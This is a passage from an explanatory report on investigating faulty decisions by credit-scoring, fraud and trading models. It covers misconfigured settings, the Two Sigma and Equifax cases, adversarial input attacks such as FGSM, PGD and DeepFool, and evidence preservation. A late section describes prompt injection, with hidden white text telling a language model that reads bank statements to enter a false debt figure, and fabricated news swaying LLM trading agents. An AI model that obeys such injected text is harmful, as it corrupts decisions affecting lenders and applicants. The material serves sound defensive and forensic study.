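Too many splits cause a different kind of error. Suppose the lender also records facts about each borrower that don't affect the risk, and a deep tree uses them to split the file into groups of ten loans. In a high-debt group with a true risk of 15%, there is a 54% chance that at most one borrower defaulted. The tree then scores the group at 10% or less, and the lender approves it. The lender also refuses the roughly 9% of ordinary-debt groups in which two or more borrowers happened to default. With 200 loans in each group, it would approve only about 3% of the high-debt groups.

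Ordinary validation is good at finding this fault, because it routinely compares how well a tree fits its training data with how well it fits loans held back from training. A tree that has learned chance patterns fits the training data much better. An individual decision may still be puzzling, because another applicant with almost the same finances got the opposite answer. Deep trees also give a single false label more influence, so a label error that would otherwise be harmless may combine with a wrong depth setting to cause a wrong decision.

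### Weights for rare classes

Frauds made up about 1% of the transfers in the Italian data that Paladini and colleagues used, so a detector that passed every transfer would be about 99% accurate. Analysts therefore often count each fraud many times in the training loss, which raises the penalty for missing one.

If the lender counts each default k times, the model learns odds of default that are k times too high. A common choice is to give defaults and non-defaults equal total weight, which in the invented file means k = 9,396/604, or about 15.6. The weight on debt stays at 0.6, but the intercept rises by 2.74. High-debt applicants then score 73% and ordinary ones 45%, so a lender with a 10% cut-off refuses them all.

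The weighted model ranks applicants exactly as before, and a cut-off of 63% would reproduce the correct decisions. The error comes from combining the weight with a cut-off that doesn't match it, perhaps because different teams set them. The opposite mismatch is harder to notice. Suppose a bank counts each fraud 99 times when training its detector and blocks payments that score above 50%, which corresponds to a true fraud risk of 1%. If somebody retrains the detector without the weight but keeps the cut-off, the bank will block only payments that are more likely than not to be fraudulent, so a payment with a 30% chance of fraud will go through. AUC cannot reveal either mismatch because it depends only on ranking, but comparing predicted with recorded frauds reveals both.

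### A wrong cut-off

When only the cut-off is wrong, the system calculates the right score but takes the wrong action. The invented lender's cut-off should be 0.10. If an employee types 10 because the form seems to ask for a percentage, every applicant gets a loan, since no probability can exceed 10. If she types 0.01, the lender refuses everyone.

Smaller errors are harder to see. A cut-off of 0.12 implies that one avoided default is worth about seven good customers instead of nine. This changes no decisions in the invented model because the only scores are 5% and 15%. A real lender would also approve applicants with scores between 10% and 12%, and their loans would look much like the others.

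The approval rate can reveal a wrong cut-off, but tests of the model's estimates cannot, because they check only the scores. When the system works correctly, it refuses one applicant in ten, so a day without refusals would stand out at a lender with many applicants. A single disputed decision is easier to check if the log records both the score and the action. A refusal at a score of 5% or an approval at 15% suggests a fault in the cut-off or in the code that applies it.

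The table collects the faults that can be worked through in the invented file, with the poisoned labels for comparison.

| Fault | Ordinary-debt score | High-debt score | Who gets a loan | High-debt default rate in the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 15.0% | Ordinary debt only | 15.0% |
| Penalty of 1,000 | 5.9% | 7.7% | Everyone | 15.0% |
| Training stopped after 10 steps | 6.0% | 8.1% | Everyone | 15.0% |
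| Tree with no splits | 6.0% | 6.0% | Everyone | 15.0% |
| Each default counted 15.6 times | 45.2% | 73.3% | Nobody | 15.0% |
| Cut-off of 10 instead of 0.10 | 5.0% | 15.0% | Everyone | 15.0% |
| 70 poisoned labels | 5.0% | 8.0% | Everyone | 8.0% |

### Two Sigma's decorrelation settings

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2025) has described in detail how settings went wrong at Two Sigma, a New York firm that invests clients' money based on computer models' forecasts. In January 2025 the SEC announced a settlement with two of the firm's companies over weaknesses in how they controlled their models.

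According to the SEC's order, Two Sigma kept parameters of its live models in a database that the people who built the models could edit. They included decorrelation parameters, which controlled how far a model's forecasts had to differ from those of the firm's other models. Two Sigma's real method was no doubt more elaborate, but an invented example shows the effect of changing them. Suppose the existing models forecast that a share will rise by 2%, and a new model forecasts 3%. With full decorrelation, the new model adds only the extra 1%, and the combined forecast is 3%. If someone switches decorrelation off, the new model adds its full 3%, the combined forecast becomes 5%, and the firm buys more of the share than it intended. The whole 3% also appears to be the new model's own contribution.

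The SEC found that one Two Sigma employee made unauthorised changes to 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023. Two Sigma had a ticket process for approving changes, but a model builder with write access could alter a model's numbers after approval without filing a ticket.

Staff had recognised the vulnerabilities by March 2019. The SEC dates the firm's response to August 2023 in its announcement but to October in its order.

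The order puts the effect at more than $400 million of gains for some funds and about $165 million of shortfalls for other clients. *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025), an article in the local newspaper West Side Spirit, attributes figures of $450 million and $170 million to the firm and adds that some of the gains went to funds in which Two Sigma employees invest. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected clients. The two companies agreed to penalties of $45 million each, $90 million in total, without admitting or denying the findings. The total also settled an unrelated charge about whistleblowers, so it is not an exact measure of the penalty the SEC thought the model failures deserved.

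The gains were larger than the losses. Trades that the approved models would not have made were still faulty decisions in the sense used here, even when they made a profit. A client who had done unexpectedly well would have had little reason to ask why.

In September 2025 the SEC brought a civil case against Jian Wu, a former model builder at Two Sigma, and federal prosecutors charged him with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that he secretly changed at least 14 models he had created or helped to create, so that they effectively copied the forecasts of other Two Sigma models while he presented them as original. *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges that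 the changes helped him obtain about $23 million in year-end pay. It also alleges that he tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform, and that he changed the parameters again after the firm found out, to hide what he had done.

No court has tested these allegations, and Wu is presumed innocent of the criminal charges, according to Investment Executive's *Quant developer allegedly duped firm*. His lawyers argued in a December 2023 defamation case against Two Sigma that he had performed exceptionally well, that his pay reflected this, and that the firm's statements had ruined his reputation, according to West Side Spirit. The case ended the following year. Prosecutors described him as a fugitive when they announced the indictment, and there appear to be no public reports of an arrest, plea or judgment since.

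### A mistake, an unauthorised change or sabotage

Two Sigma called these numbers parameters and stored them as such. Under the definition used here, a decorrelation parameter is a hyperparameter, because a person chooses it and training does not learn it from data. The lender's penalty acts during training and its effect stays in the weights, so changing the setting afterwards does nothing until somebody retrains the model. But changes to Two Sigma's decorrelation parameters after release altered the behaviour of models already in use. Baggili and Behzadan treat tampering with a finished model as a separate branch of investigation from faults in training, and the Two Sigma changes belong mostly under tampering.

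Suppose an investigator finds that a decorrelation parameter is 0 when the approved value is 1. An employee with permission to change it may have mistyped the value, skipped the approval because they thought 0 would work better, or wanted to damage the firm. In each case, the database would hold the same 0 and the model would place the same trades.

The allegations against Wu do not quite fit any of the three. The authorities describe deception motivated by pay, with the clients' losses as a side effect, so "sabotage" would be the wrong word even if they prove everything. The SEC's settlement with the firm required only that the changes were unauthorised and that the firm had failed to supervise the person who made them.

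Evidence about motive has to come from the circumstances in which a setting was changed. A typing error might explain one wrong value, but it is a poor explanation for wrong values in 14 models over 21 months. If the prosecutors are right that the later changes were meant to conceal the earlier ones, that attempt would be stronger evidence of motive than any parameter value. The final settings in the database would also differ from those behind the disputed trades, which is one reason to preserve dated configuration records.

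Occasionally a setting becomes wrong without anyone changing it. Baggili and Behzadan mention that cosmic rays can flip single bits in a processor or memory. In the standard binary floating-point format, flipping one particular bit turns the invented lender's weight of 0.6 into 0.15. The intercept would stay at −2.935, and a high-debt applicant would score 6.7%. This is very unlikely to explain any given case, but comparing the live weights with a saved copy would show whether it had happened.

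### Coding errors in credit scores

A wrong setting is an incorrect value for something the system lets somebody choose, while a coding error is an instruction that does not do what the approved design requires. The two can produce identical models. Suppose the lender's analyst correctly enters a penalty of 0.001 in an in-house program, but the programmer has mistakenly written the code to pass that number on as C. The weight falls to 0.15 and the applicant scores 7.7%, as before. But the configuration record shows the approved value, "penalty 0.001", so an investigator who only compares settings with their approved values will find nothing wrong.

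Equifax's error of March 2022 was of this second kind. The company had introduced "test code" on a live scoring server, and this code calculated date-dependent facts from a fixed date, according to CFPB's *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*. Comparing the facts calculated before and after 17 March would probably have revealed the problem, but testing the scoring formulas on stored, correct facts would not have, because the error arose in the step before scoring.

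American Banker's *CFPB orders Equifax to pay $15 million for credit reporting errors* reports that of the more than 600,000 people whose scores were at least 10 points too low, 139,000 lost 25 points or more. Equifax had earlier said that fewer than 300,000 consumers had a shift of 25 points or more. Both figures can be true, because Equifax counted shifts in either direction and the later figure counts only drops. The difference may include scores that were too high. If so, lenders would have given some borrowers better terms than their records justified, and those borrowers had no reason to complain.

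Equifax also said that most scores did not shift, and that only a small number of consumers may have received a different credit decision. This is plausible for approvals, but it may not cover borrowers who were approved at a higher interest rate. The law firm Orrick (2025) reported that Equifax consented to the CFPB's order without admitting wrongdoing.

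## How altered inputs produce a wrong decision

Even if the lender's records and settings are sound, its model can approve the wrong applicant because the debt figure it receives is false. The model calculates log-odds = −2.935 + 0.6x, where x is the debt figure. A high-debt applicant scores 15% with the true value, x = 2.0. If the model receives x = 0.82 instead, the log-odds are −2.443 and the score falls to 8.0%, the same as the applicant's score from the model trained with the 70 poisoned labels. Past records contain only the values 0 and 2, so we assume from here on that the application form accepts any figure on the same scale.

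### A change within a budget

An adversarial input is one that somebody alters at inference so that the model gives the answer the sender wants. In the usual formal definition, which Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, take from research on images, the altered case lies within a small distance of the original and the model gets it wrong. For a lender with a 10% cut-off, this becomes

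distance between x′ and x ≤ ε, and f(x′) ≤ 0.10 < f(x)

where x is the true record, x′ the altered one and f the estimated chance of default. The budget, ε, is the largest change the sender can make, or dares to.

The distance between the original and altered inputs can be measured in different ways. Many attacks limit the largest change to any single field. Others limit the number of fields changed, which may suit a loan form better if each false entry needs its own forged document.

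In the invented model, the score crosses the cut-off at x = 1.23, so the applicant needs a budget of at least 0.77 to be approved. With a budget of 0.5, she could report x = 1.5, but she would score 11.6% and the lender would still refuse her.

### How an attacker finds the change

With one input, the attacker obviously reports less debt. With dozens of inputs, the best combination of changes is harder to guess, but an attacker who has the model can calculate it. Where training works out how the loss changes with each parameter, the attacker keeps the parameters fixed and works out how it changes with each input. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this once:

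x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

- L is the loss on this record, and y is the label the attacker wants to get away from, here 1 for default.
- ∇ₓL is the list of slopes, one for each input, that show how the loss changes as that input rises.
- sign keeps only the plus or minus of each slope, so every input moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. A high loss on the label "default" means a low estimated chance of default.

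Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recalculates the slopes after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

α is the step size, and the projection Π pulls back any input that has moved more than ε from its starting value. With ε = 1.18 and α = 0.2, the applicant's debt goes from 2.0 to 1.8, 1.6, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.0. The sixth step would lower it to 0.8, a total change of 1.2, which exceeds ε, so the projection returns it to 0.82, the value FGSM reaches in one step.

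The two methods always give the same result on a linear model if PGD has enough steps. In logistic regression, the slope of the loss for input j is (f − y) × wⱼ, where wⱼ is that input's weight. When y = 1, f − y is always negative because f is always below 1. The direction for each input therefore depends only on the sign of its weight and stays the same at every PGD step. Both methods move every input by ε in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight, which lowers the log-odds by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In a neural network, the slopes vary with the inputs, so PGD may find a more effective change.

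In that sum, small changes to several inputs add up. The survey by Zeng and colleagues gives the original argument for FGSM, that changing each of n inputs with average weight m by ε shifts the total by about ε × m × n. The invented lender's one input, with a weight of 0.6, has to move by 0.77. If the model had ten inputs with about that weight, moving each by 0.077 would be enough.

DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the decision, with no fixed limit on the size of that change. It treats the model as linear around the current record, calculates the shortest move to the boundary between the two decisions, makes that move, and repeats until the decision changes. It then overshoots slightly so that the record lands on the other side of the boundary. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues, 2023) describes DeepFool as designed mainly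 for linear models, where a single move is enough. With an overshoot of 2.5%, DeepFool would change the applicant's reported debt to 1.21, giving a score of 9.9%.

### Whether a lie on a form counts

An applicant who owes 2.0 but writes 0.82 to change the decision, and succeeds, has produced an adversarial input, even if she knows nothing about machine learning. If a broker mistypes the same figure, that is an input error. Most false figures on loan forms probably come from people who know nothing about the model.

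An applicant who knows the model can tell a smaller lie. Without that knowledge, she might claim ordinary debt, and a single bank statement could show how far that is from the truth. If she knows the weight and the cut-off, she can report 1.2, which scores 9.8% and differs from the true figure by only 0.8. In a model with many inputs, she would also know which field is worth falsifying. Zeng and colleagues describe a method by Pandey and others that picks fields with moderate influence, which can change the result but attract less scrutiny than the most important ones. Attackers who focused on those fields needed about 75% fewer trial queries.

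The comparison with images fails here because altering a photograph's pixels leaves its content unchanged, so the model is wrong about what the picture shows. The lender's model makes the right decision for someone with a debt of 0.82, but the real applicant does not have that debt. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of changing "employed" to "unemployed", which is a tiny change by some numerical measures but produces a different application.

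The applicant could also change the facts behind the figure. If she pays off part of her debt and truthfully reports 1.2, she has deceived nobody. But if she moves the debt to her brother's account for a week, the figure is accurate when she reports it even though her risk is about the same as before.

Payment fraud usually involves true figures too. If a thief sends €2,500 instead of €10,000 to avoid attention, the bank correctly records €2,500. The thief has exploited a limitation of the model, but approving the payment is not a faulty decision in the sense used here, because the approved model gave its normal answer to true inputs.

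### What a financial record allows

An attacker can slightly change any pixel of an image but has less freedom with financial records, because a basic validity check would reject altered records that break the rules those records must follow.

Categorical data is one obstacle for an attacker. Many models store home ownership as several columns, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. An attack that shifts these values by 0.1 could leave an applicant with 0.9 in the tenant column and 0.1 in the owner column, which is not a valid record. To keep the record valid, the attacker has to replace one category with another, and that may be too large a change or push the decision the wrong way.

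Some fields must be consistent with each other. If the form asks for mortgage debt, card debt and total debt, an applicant who lowers the total must also lower one of the parts. A loan of $10,000 at 12% a year over 36 months has a monthly instalment of $332.14, so a record with the same terms and an instalment of $300 is wrong.

An applicant can misstate her income, but she cannot easily rewrite her credit bureau file or the lender's internal score. Some of the changes she can make are harder than others. Stating a false loan purpose takes no effort, while a false income may require a forged payslip. A thief who lowers the amount of a transfer gets less money. A limit that lets every field change by 0.1 doesn't account for these differences.

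The choice of rules can greatly change the result of a security test. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) attacked a neural network using loans from Lending Club, a US online lender. They first ran the attack without any rules and discarded the invalid records afterwards, which left an average of only 3.7 altered records that were both valid and successful. When they built the loan rules into the attack and restricted it to fields a borrower can change, the same budget produced an average of 2,832.3 valid successes. The first figure was low mainly because the unrestricted attack broke the rules so often, so it makes the model look much more secure than it is.

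Restrictions can also help the bank. In the same study's tests on online payments, building the validity rules into the attack raised the number of successful attacks, but limiting the attacker to fields a fraudster controls reduced it.

Newer attacks include the rules from the start. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) uses two of them. CAPGD, an adaptation of PGD, turns each rule into a penalty that grows the further a record is from satisfying it. MOEVA searches for records that change the model's answer, stay close to the original and satisfy the rules.

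### Attacking a copy of the model

Outsiders rarely have the parameters of a lender's model, so they may build a substitute. Lunghi and colleagues describe how an attacker sends many queries to the real system, trains a substitute to imitate its outputs and then designs an attack on the substitute. An attacker may also train the substitute on other data of the same kind. The attack often works on the real system too, because models trained on similar data tend to have similar decision boundaries.

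Suppose a fraudster's copy of the invented model is log-odds = −2.9 + 0.5x. It scores a reported debt of 1.4 at just under 10%, but the real model scores it at 11.0%, so the loan is refused. If the fraudster leaves a margin and reports 1.2, the real score is 9.8% and the loan is approved. Both parameters in the copy were wrong, but the fraudster could still use it to work out which way to change the reported debt and by roughly how much.

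Attacks can also transfer between different types of model. Zeng and colleagues report an experiment by Foka and others, who used FGSM on a logistic regression to disguise card frauds, then tried the altered records on a random forest. The attack transferred with 94% efficacy. However, to protect privacy, the dataset's publisher released most columns as mathematical mixtures of the original fields, so an altered record may not correspond to any real purchase.

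Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020) had already dealt with this problem in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*. Bank detectors rely largely on totals and averages, and if an attack method sets a daily total and an average that contradict each other, no payment will produce both. They therefore started with payments that a thief could really make and calculated the totals and averages from those.

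Their simulated thief chooses the amount and time of each payment and sends only those that a substitute detector accepts, much like the one that Paladini and colleagues later used. The substitute is usually a random forest trained on bank data, and a month of the customer's past transactions is enough to estimate its inputs.

The researchers also used real transfers with synthetic frauds added, and assumed the bank would inspect the most suspicious 1% of transfers. A thief who knew nothing about the detector, and relied on a substitute detector trained on older data, got 98% to 100% of the fraudulent payments past logistic regression and 60% to 63% past a random forest. In the costliest of these tests, the thief took €16.2 million from 320 customers. Knowing which inputs the detector used did not help much. A thief who knew everything about the detector could avoid detection entirely by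 choosing payments cautiously.

The abstract gives an evasion rate of 60% to 100%, but in one test against a detector that learned from analysts' feedback, only 45% of payments got through. These rates count individual payments, which makes the attack look safer for the thief than it was. When the thief tried to send 20 payments of €2,500 from each account, 63% of those sent got past the random forest, but the bank detected 93% of the attacks. A bank that stops the account after the first alert would lose less than the totals suggest. The payments it misses may also corrupt its next set of training data.

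### The Twente tests on loan applications

Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, tested loan models against altered inputs at the University of Twente. They used about 396,000 Lending Club loans to compare logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer, a newer type of network that weighs the fields of a record against each other. The attacks could alter only income, debt-to-income ratio, card balance, the share of the card limit in use, loan purpose and postcode.

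The study tested FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and salt-and-pepper noise, which pushes randomly chosen values to their minimum or maximum and swaps some categories. FGSM and PGD altered defaulters' data to make them look like borrowers who would repay, and could move a field by a tenth of its range. For income, that allows a sizeable misstatement. A quarter of the borrowers earned more than $90,000, so a tenth of the range is at least $9,000.

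The table shows the results for models trained on unaltered loans. Recall is the share of actual defaulters that the model identifies. PGD gave the same figures as FGSM for logistic regression and the transformer, and nearly the same for the neural network.

| Model | Test records | AUC | Recall of defaults | Predicted defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Unaltered | 0.904 | 0.758 | 17,453 |
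| | FGSM | 0.862 | 0.650 | 16,118 |
| | DeepFool | 0.870 | 0.562 | 15,042 |
| | Salt-and-pepper | 0.861 | 0.737 | 18,817 |
| Neural network | Unaltered | 0.901 | 0.773 | 18,325 |
| | FGSM | 0.873 | 0.698 | 17,394 |
| | DeepFool | 0.878 | 0.751 | 18,054 |
| | Salt-and-pepper | 0.855 | 0.748 | 19,526 |
| Transformer | Unaltered | 0.905 | 0.759 | 17,383 |
| | FGSM | 0.868 | 0.656 | 16,113 |
| | DeepFool | 0.856 | 0.505 | 14,257 |
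| | Salt-and-pepper | 0.864 | 0.739 | 18,737 |

Each test covered about 62,600 loans, of which roughly 12,300 ended in default. FGSM made the logistic regression model miss about 1,300 more defaulters and did not change its predictions for borrowers who repaid. Random noise made the model miss only about 260 more defaulters, but it also made the model wrongly flag some 1,600 more good borrowers as defaulters. Predicted defaults therefore fell under the targeted attack and rose under the noise.

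AUC can understate the damage. For logistic regression, DeepFool lowered AUC less than FGSM did but made the model miss far more defaulters. DeepFool moves records just across the decision boundary, which changes the decision without changing the ranking very much. It had no fixed limit on how much it could change a record, so its results don't show that it is stronger than FGSM when the changes are the same size. The drop in the transformer's recall to 0.505 is also uncertain, because another set of averages in the same paper gives 0.602.

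The list of changeable fields includes some that an attacker could not always change. For example, a lender that gets card balances from a credit bureau doesn't rely on what the applicant types. The attacks could also change income without changing the debt-to-income ratio to match, and a lender could notice the mismatch. Niewzwaag and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks do not fully reflect such constraints or a lender's checks.

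### Why the retrained models did better under attack

The same study tested a common defence, adversarial training, in which the lender adds altered records with their correct labels to the training file. Altered records made up one fifth of each training set. After training on FGSM records, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.947 on FGSM tests, higher than the original model's 0.904 on unaltered loans. The transformer reached 0.980.

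FGSM and PGD attacks can make defaulters easier for a retrained model to find, which an attack should not do. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that these attacks shift records by a fixed amount, and that the retrained model learns to recognise the shift. The share of good borrowers the model identified did not change under these attacks, so it appears that only defaulters' records had moved and that the shift itself marks a record as a default.

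The invented lender could get the same effect by adding copies of past defaulters with their debt changed to 0.82. No repaid loan in its file has that value, so a decision tree would learn that 0.82 means default. The tree would catch the next applicant who falsely reported 0.82, but it might well miss one who reported 0.5. It would also refuse an applicant whose debt really was 0.82.

The high scores are also doubtful because the altered test records must have been calculated from a model other than the retrained one, presumably the original. An FGSM attack calculated from a logistic regression's own weights lowers the estimated chance of default for every defaulter it alters, so recall cannot rise. But the retrained logistic regression identified 71% of defaulters on unaltered loans and 87% under FGSM. An attacker who knew about the retraining would calculate a new attack from the retrained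 model.

The protection also carried over poorly to other attacks. Models trained on FGSM or PGD did about as well against random noise as models with no special training. The neural network trained on FGSM identified only 63% of defaulters under DeepFool, compared with 75% before retraining. Training on a mixture of attacks gave more even results, but the tests used the same kinds of attack as the training. The pattern was the same when the experiment was repeated on loans from Prosper, another online lender.

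### Market data, news and hidden instructions

Trading models take many of their inputs from public markets, where an attacker can influence the figures by trading. Zeng and colleagues describe a version of PGD that adds real orders to the order book, the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell. Order sizes had to be whole numbers and stay within a capital budget, which made expensive, rarely traded shares harder to attack. Companies can also shape the figures they publish. In simulations by Raff and others (2025), also reported in the survey, an attack that kept the accounts consistent both inflated earnings and lowered a fraud indicator about half the time. Both attacks assumed access to the model's gradients, which few outsiders have.

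Trading agents built on language models also read the news, so an attacker may need only a social media account. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tested this in about 10,000 simulated decisions on 15 US stocks. Fabricated news changed the agent's decision 62% of the time on average, and two 30-word texts did so every time. Part of this result resembles the false debt figure, since reacting to the claim might have been sensible if it had been true. But removing the named source or the word "BREAKING" from a successful text cut its success from 100% to 0% without changing the claim, so the agent was responding to signs of credibility that anyone can type. The main agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive model from 2024, and any change in the number of shares counted as a success, so the figures may overstate how often an attacker could profit.

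Language models are also open to prompt injection, in which text supplied as data contains instructions that the model follows. Suppose the invented lender uses a language model to read bank statements and enter the applicant's debt. Someone could hide an instruction to enter 0.82 in white text on a white page. The loan model would then work correctly and return 8%, even if the applicant had filled in the form truthfully. In the trading tests, overt commands to the agent worked only 14% of the time, which Wang and Saxena attribute to its firm trading goal. A program that copies figures from documents may behave differently. Wang and Saxena also describe an experiment by Rizvani and others in which hidden text and lookalike letters in one day of headlines lowered a simulated trading system's annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points. Published tests on loan documents seem scarce, so it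 is hard to estimate how often such an instruction would work against a lender.

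## Securing the evidence

Lenders usually want to repair a model as soon as they discover a faulty decision, but the repair may destroy the evidence of what went wrong. Suppose the invented lender notices on Monday that it approved a high-debt applicant who scored about 8%. It retrains the model overnight from a fresh extract of its loan records, using the approved settings, and on Tuesday high-debt applicants correctly score 15%. But if the new model file has overwritten the old one, nobody can check whether the old weight on debt was 0.25 (false labels), 0.15 (a mistyped penalty) or 0.6 (a correct model that received a false debt figure). The lender then can't tell which other loans to review, or whether the fault will return when it retrains the model again.

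In a conventional computer investigation, examiners secure disks and logs. Baggili and Behzadan, who coined the term "AI forensics", argued that hyperparameters and training datasets are also evidence.

### What to copy before anyone repairs the model

The investigator should copy the items below before anyone retrains the model, patches it or returns to an earlier version.

| Evidence | What it can confirm | What it can exclude |
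|---|---|---|
| Logged input, score and decision | An altered or mistyped input, if the log differs from independent records; a wrong cut-off, if the action does not fit the score | A false input, if the logged and verified figures agree |
| Model file and its hash | A change to the model after approval, if the parameters differ from the approved copy | Such a change, if the hashes match |
| Settings and cut-off in force | A wrong setting, if a value differs from the approved one | A mistyped or edited setting, but not a coding error |
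| Training data snapshot, with its sources | Corrupted data, if records differ from the sources or are missing | False records, but not a misleading selection of true ones |
| Training code, random seeds and software versions | A wrong setting, if an update changed a default value | Nothing alone, but retraining tests depend on them |
| Change tickets | An unauthorised change to data or settings, if it has no ticket | Nothing alone, because an approved change can still be wrong |
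| Access logs | That a particular account edited the data, settings or inputs | Edits inside the firm, if the logs are complete |

The training snapshot is of limited use without its sources, because a model trained on a poisoned file is consistent with that file. The investigator needs the payment records to find false labels. She also needs to know who supplied each loan record and when, so that she can find real loans that an attacker added.

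An access log that shows no unauthorized access doesn't rule out corrupted training data, wrong settings or altered inputs. An applicant can lie about her debts without accessing the lender's systems. In the fraud simulation by Paladini and colleagues, the bank itself wrote the false labels after its detector missed a theft. At Two Sigma, model builders had legitimate access to the parameter database, so an investigator there would have had to compare their edits with the change tickets.

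### Hashes and the chain of custody

A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. If someone changes the weight in the model file from 0.6 to 0.25, the hash changes completely. With a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash. Baggili and Behzadan suggest that hashing may authenticate a model more reliably than a watermark, an identifying pattern built into the model, because an attacker might forge or alter the watermark.

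The lender needs a hash of its model file from before the trouble began. If it first hashes the file on Tuesday, it can prove only that the file has not changed since Tuesday. The lender should keep the reference hash where the model's builders cannot edit it, because anyone who can replace the model can probably also replace a hash stored beside it. Saving the same parameters in a newer file format also changes the hash, so an investigator who finds a mismatch would have to compare the parameters directly before concluding that someone tampered with the model.

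She also needs a chain of custody, a record of who has held each piece of evidence, when, and what they did with it. She would first suspend scheduled retraining and log deletion, then copy each item, hash the copy, store it where nobody can alter it, and work on a duplicate. For the invented lender, whose model has only two parameters, this would take an afternoon at most. Meanwhile, staff can review high-debt applications by hand so that the lender doesn't keep making bad decisions.

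Evidence that keeps changing is harder to secure. Two copies of a busy customer table taken a minute apart will have different hashes, even though both are genuine. The investigator can record the time of each copy and show that nobody has altered it since, but she cannot show that it matches the table at the moment of the disputed decision. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, consider custody of such evidence an unsolved problem in the field.

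### Who can obtain which evidence

Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify investigations by what the investigator can obtain, because this limits what she can preserve and conclude. They distinguish three levels of access:

- White-box access means holding the parameters, hyperparameters, training data and the process that produced the model. The model's owner usually has it.
- Grey-box access means holding the logs and configuration of the system in use, without the parameters or training data. A bank that uses a vendor's model is typically in this position, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider the most common.
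- Black-box access means seeing only inputs, outputs and other outward behaviour. A regulator or outside investigator often starts here.

These levels describe an investigator's access, whereas Paladini and colleagues used the same words for an attacker's knowledge. Definitions also vary within forensics. *Towards AI Forensics* (Schneider and Breitinger, 2020) defines white-box access as having the source code, and grey-box access as having a compiled model and being able to watch how it uses the computer's memory. Dehghantanha and Homayoun admit that real cases don't always fit their three levels. For example, an investigator may have the parameters but not the training data.

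In the 8% case, an investigator with white-box access could compare the training labels with payment records and the penalty with its approved value. A bank with grey-box access could compare the logged debt figure with the applicant's statements. If its logs also held scores of 5.0% for ordinary debt and 8.0% for high debt, it could calculate the weight as 0.25, but it could not see why training had produced it. Schneider and Breitinger consider records of a model's actual decisions more valuable than its training data for reconstructing the model, so even a bank without the model has good reason to keep its scores. A regulator with black-box access might learn only that a high-debt applicant got a loan.

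Regulators can often obtain more evidence. The CFPB established the exact dates of Equifax's code change, and the SEC described who could edit Two Sigma's database, so both agencies evidently saw internal records. A bank may have less power over its vendor, which may withhold code, data or methodology as proprietary, according to the Federal Reserve. Dehghantanha and Homayoun write that there is no standard procedure yet for getting such evidence from a provider, and they advise asking early, before the provider updates the model.

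### What disappears first

Investigators of ordinary computers collect the most short-lived evidence first, starting with memory and ending with archives. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose a similar nine-layer order of volatility for AI systems. The table adapts it to a credit or fraud model, which has no agent whose actions need tracing and uses the bank's customer tables instead of the documents that a language model would search.

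| Evidence, most short-lived first | When it disappears |
|---|---|
| Working values in memory while the model calculates a score | Within a fraction of a second |
| The full set of inputs the model received, such as debt or the day's total payments | When the request ends, unless the system logs it |
| Messages between the application form, the credit bureau and the model | On delivery, unless something captures them |
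| The model version and cut-off loaded on the running server | At the next restart or update |
| Customer tables and the live settings database | At the next change, often the same day |
| Logs of inputs, scores and decisions | When the firm deletes old logs |
| Model files | When a new version overwrites them |
| Training data, its sources and its history of changes | When someone corrects or deletes records |

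The original order puts logs before live data stores. The table above reverses them because a bank's live data probably changes long before its logs expire. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also treat training data as the most stable layer, which is true only if the lender saved a copy at the time of training. If the lender trains directly from a live table, the evidence about last month's model changes when the collections department records a late default today. Alparslan's attacker could also delete the false row once it had served its purpose.

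Frequent retraining shortens the time available to secure the evidence. If a bank retrains its fraud detector every week or two and a customer complains two months after a payment, the detector that passed the payment may be four to eight versions old. The bank would need to keep the training file for each version.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe that the party first harmed by an incident often cannot get the evidence that would best explain it. Memory and unlogged inputs may be gone before anyone notices a problem, while the durable evidence, such as parameters and training data, usually stays with the provider. In their example, the firm, the provider and a regulator each investigate a financial adviser's AI assistant with different evidence. In lending, the problem is worst when the cause lies in a vendor's training. A bank could see that the model underestimates the risk of high debt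 but could not examine the labels or the penalty. If an applicant lied about her debt, however, the bank is the injured party and probably has the best evidence, because it has the application and can ask for statements. An applicant who was wrongly refused knows her true debt but can see nothing of the model.

The proposed workflow begins by establishing the level of access, then collects evidence in order of volatility, starting with the shortest-lived. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the workflow a scaffold and say that nobody has yet evaluated it across a set of real investigations. Copying short-lived evidence first is an old idea in computer forensics, but the particular order for AI systems is a reasoned, untested proposal.

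### Why a preserved model may give a different answer

An investigator who runs the disputed case through the preserved model may not get the recorded score. The invented model is simple enough that the same parameters and input should always give the same result, apart from tiny rounding differences, so she should first suspect that she has not recreated the original conditions. She may have the wrong model, since some lenders send a share of applications to a trial model. She may also have recalculated an input that depends on the date. If a model counts late payments over the past year, a count made in October may differ from one made in July. The log should therefore hold the inputs as the model received them, as well as the customer's raw records.

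Models that generate answers partly by chance, as many language models do, can give different answers to the same input. Even with a bank's simpler models, retraining may be harder to reproduce than scoring. Schneider and Breitinger list three reasons why an investigator may be unable to recreate an identical model: random starting values, random ordering of the training data, and hardware that does not always perform calculations in the same order.

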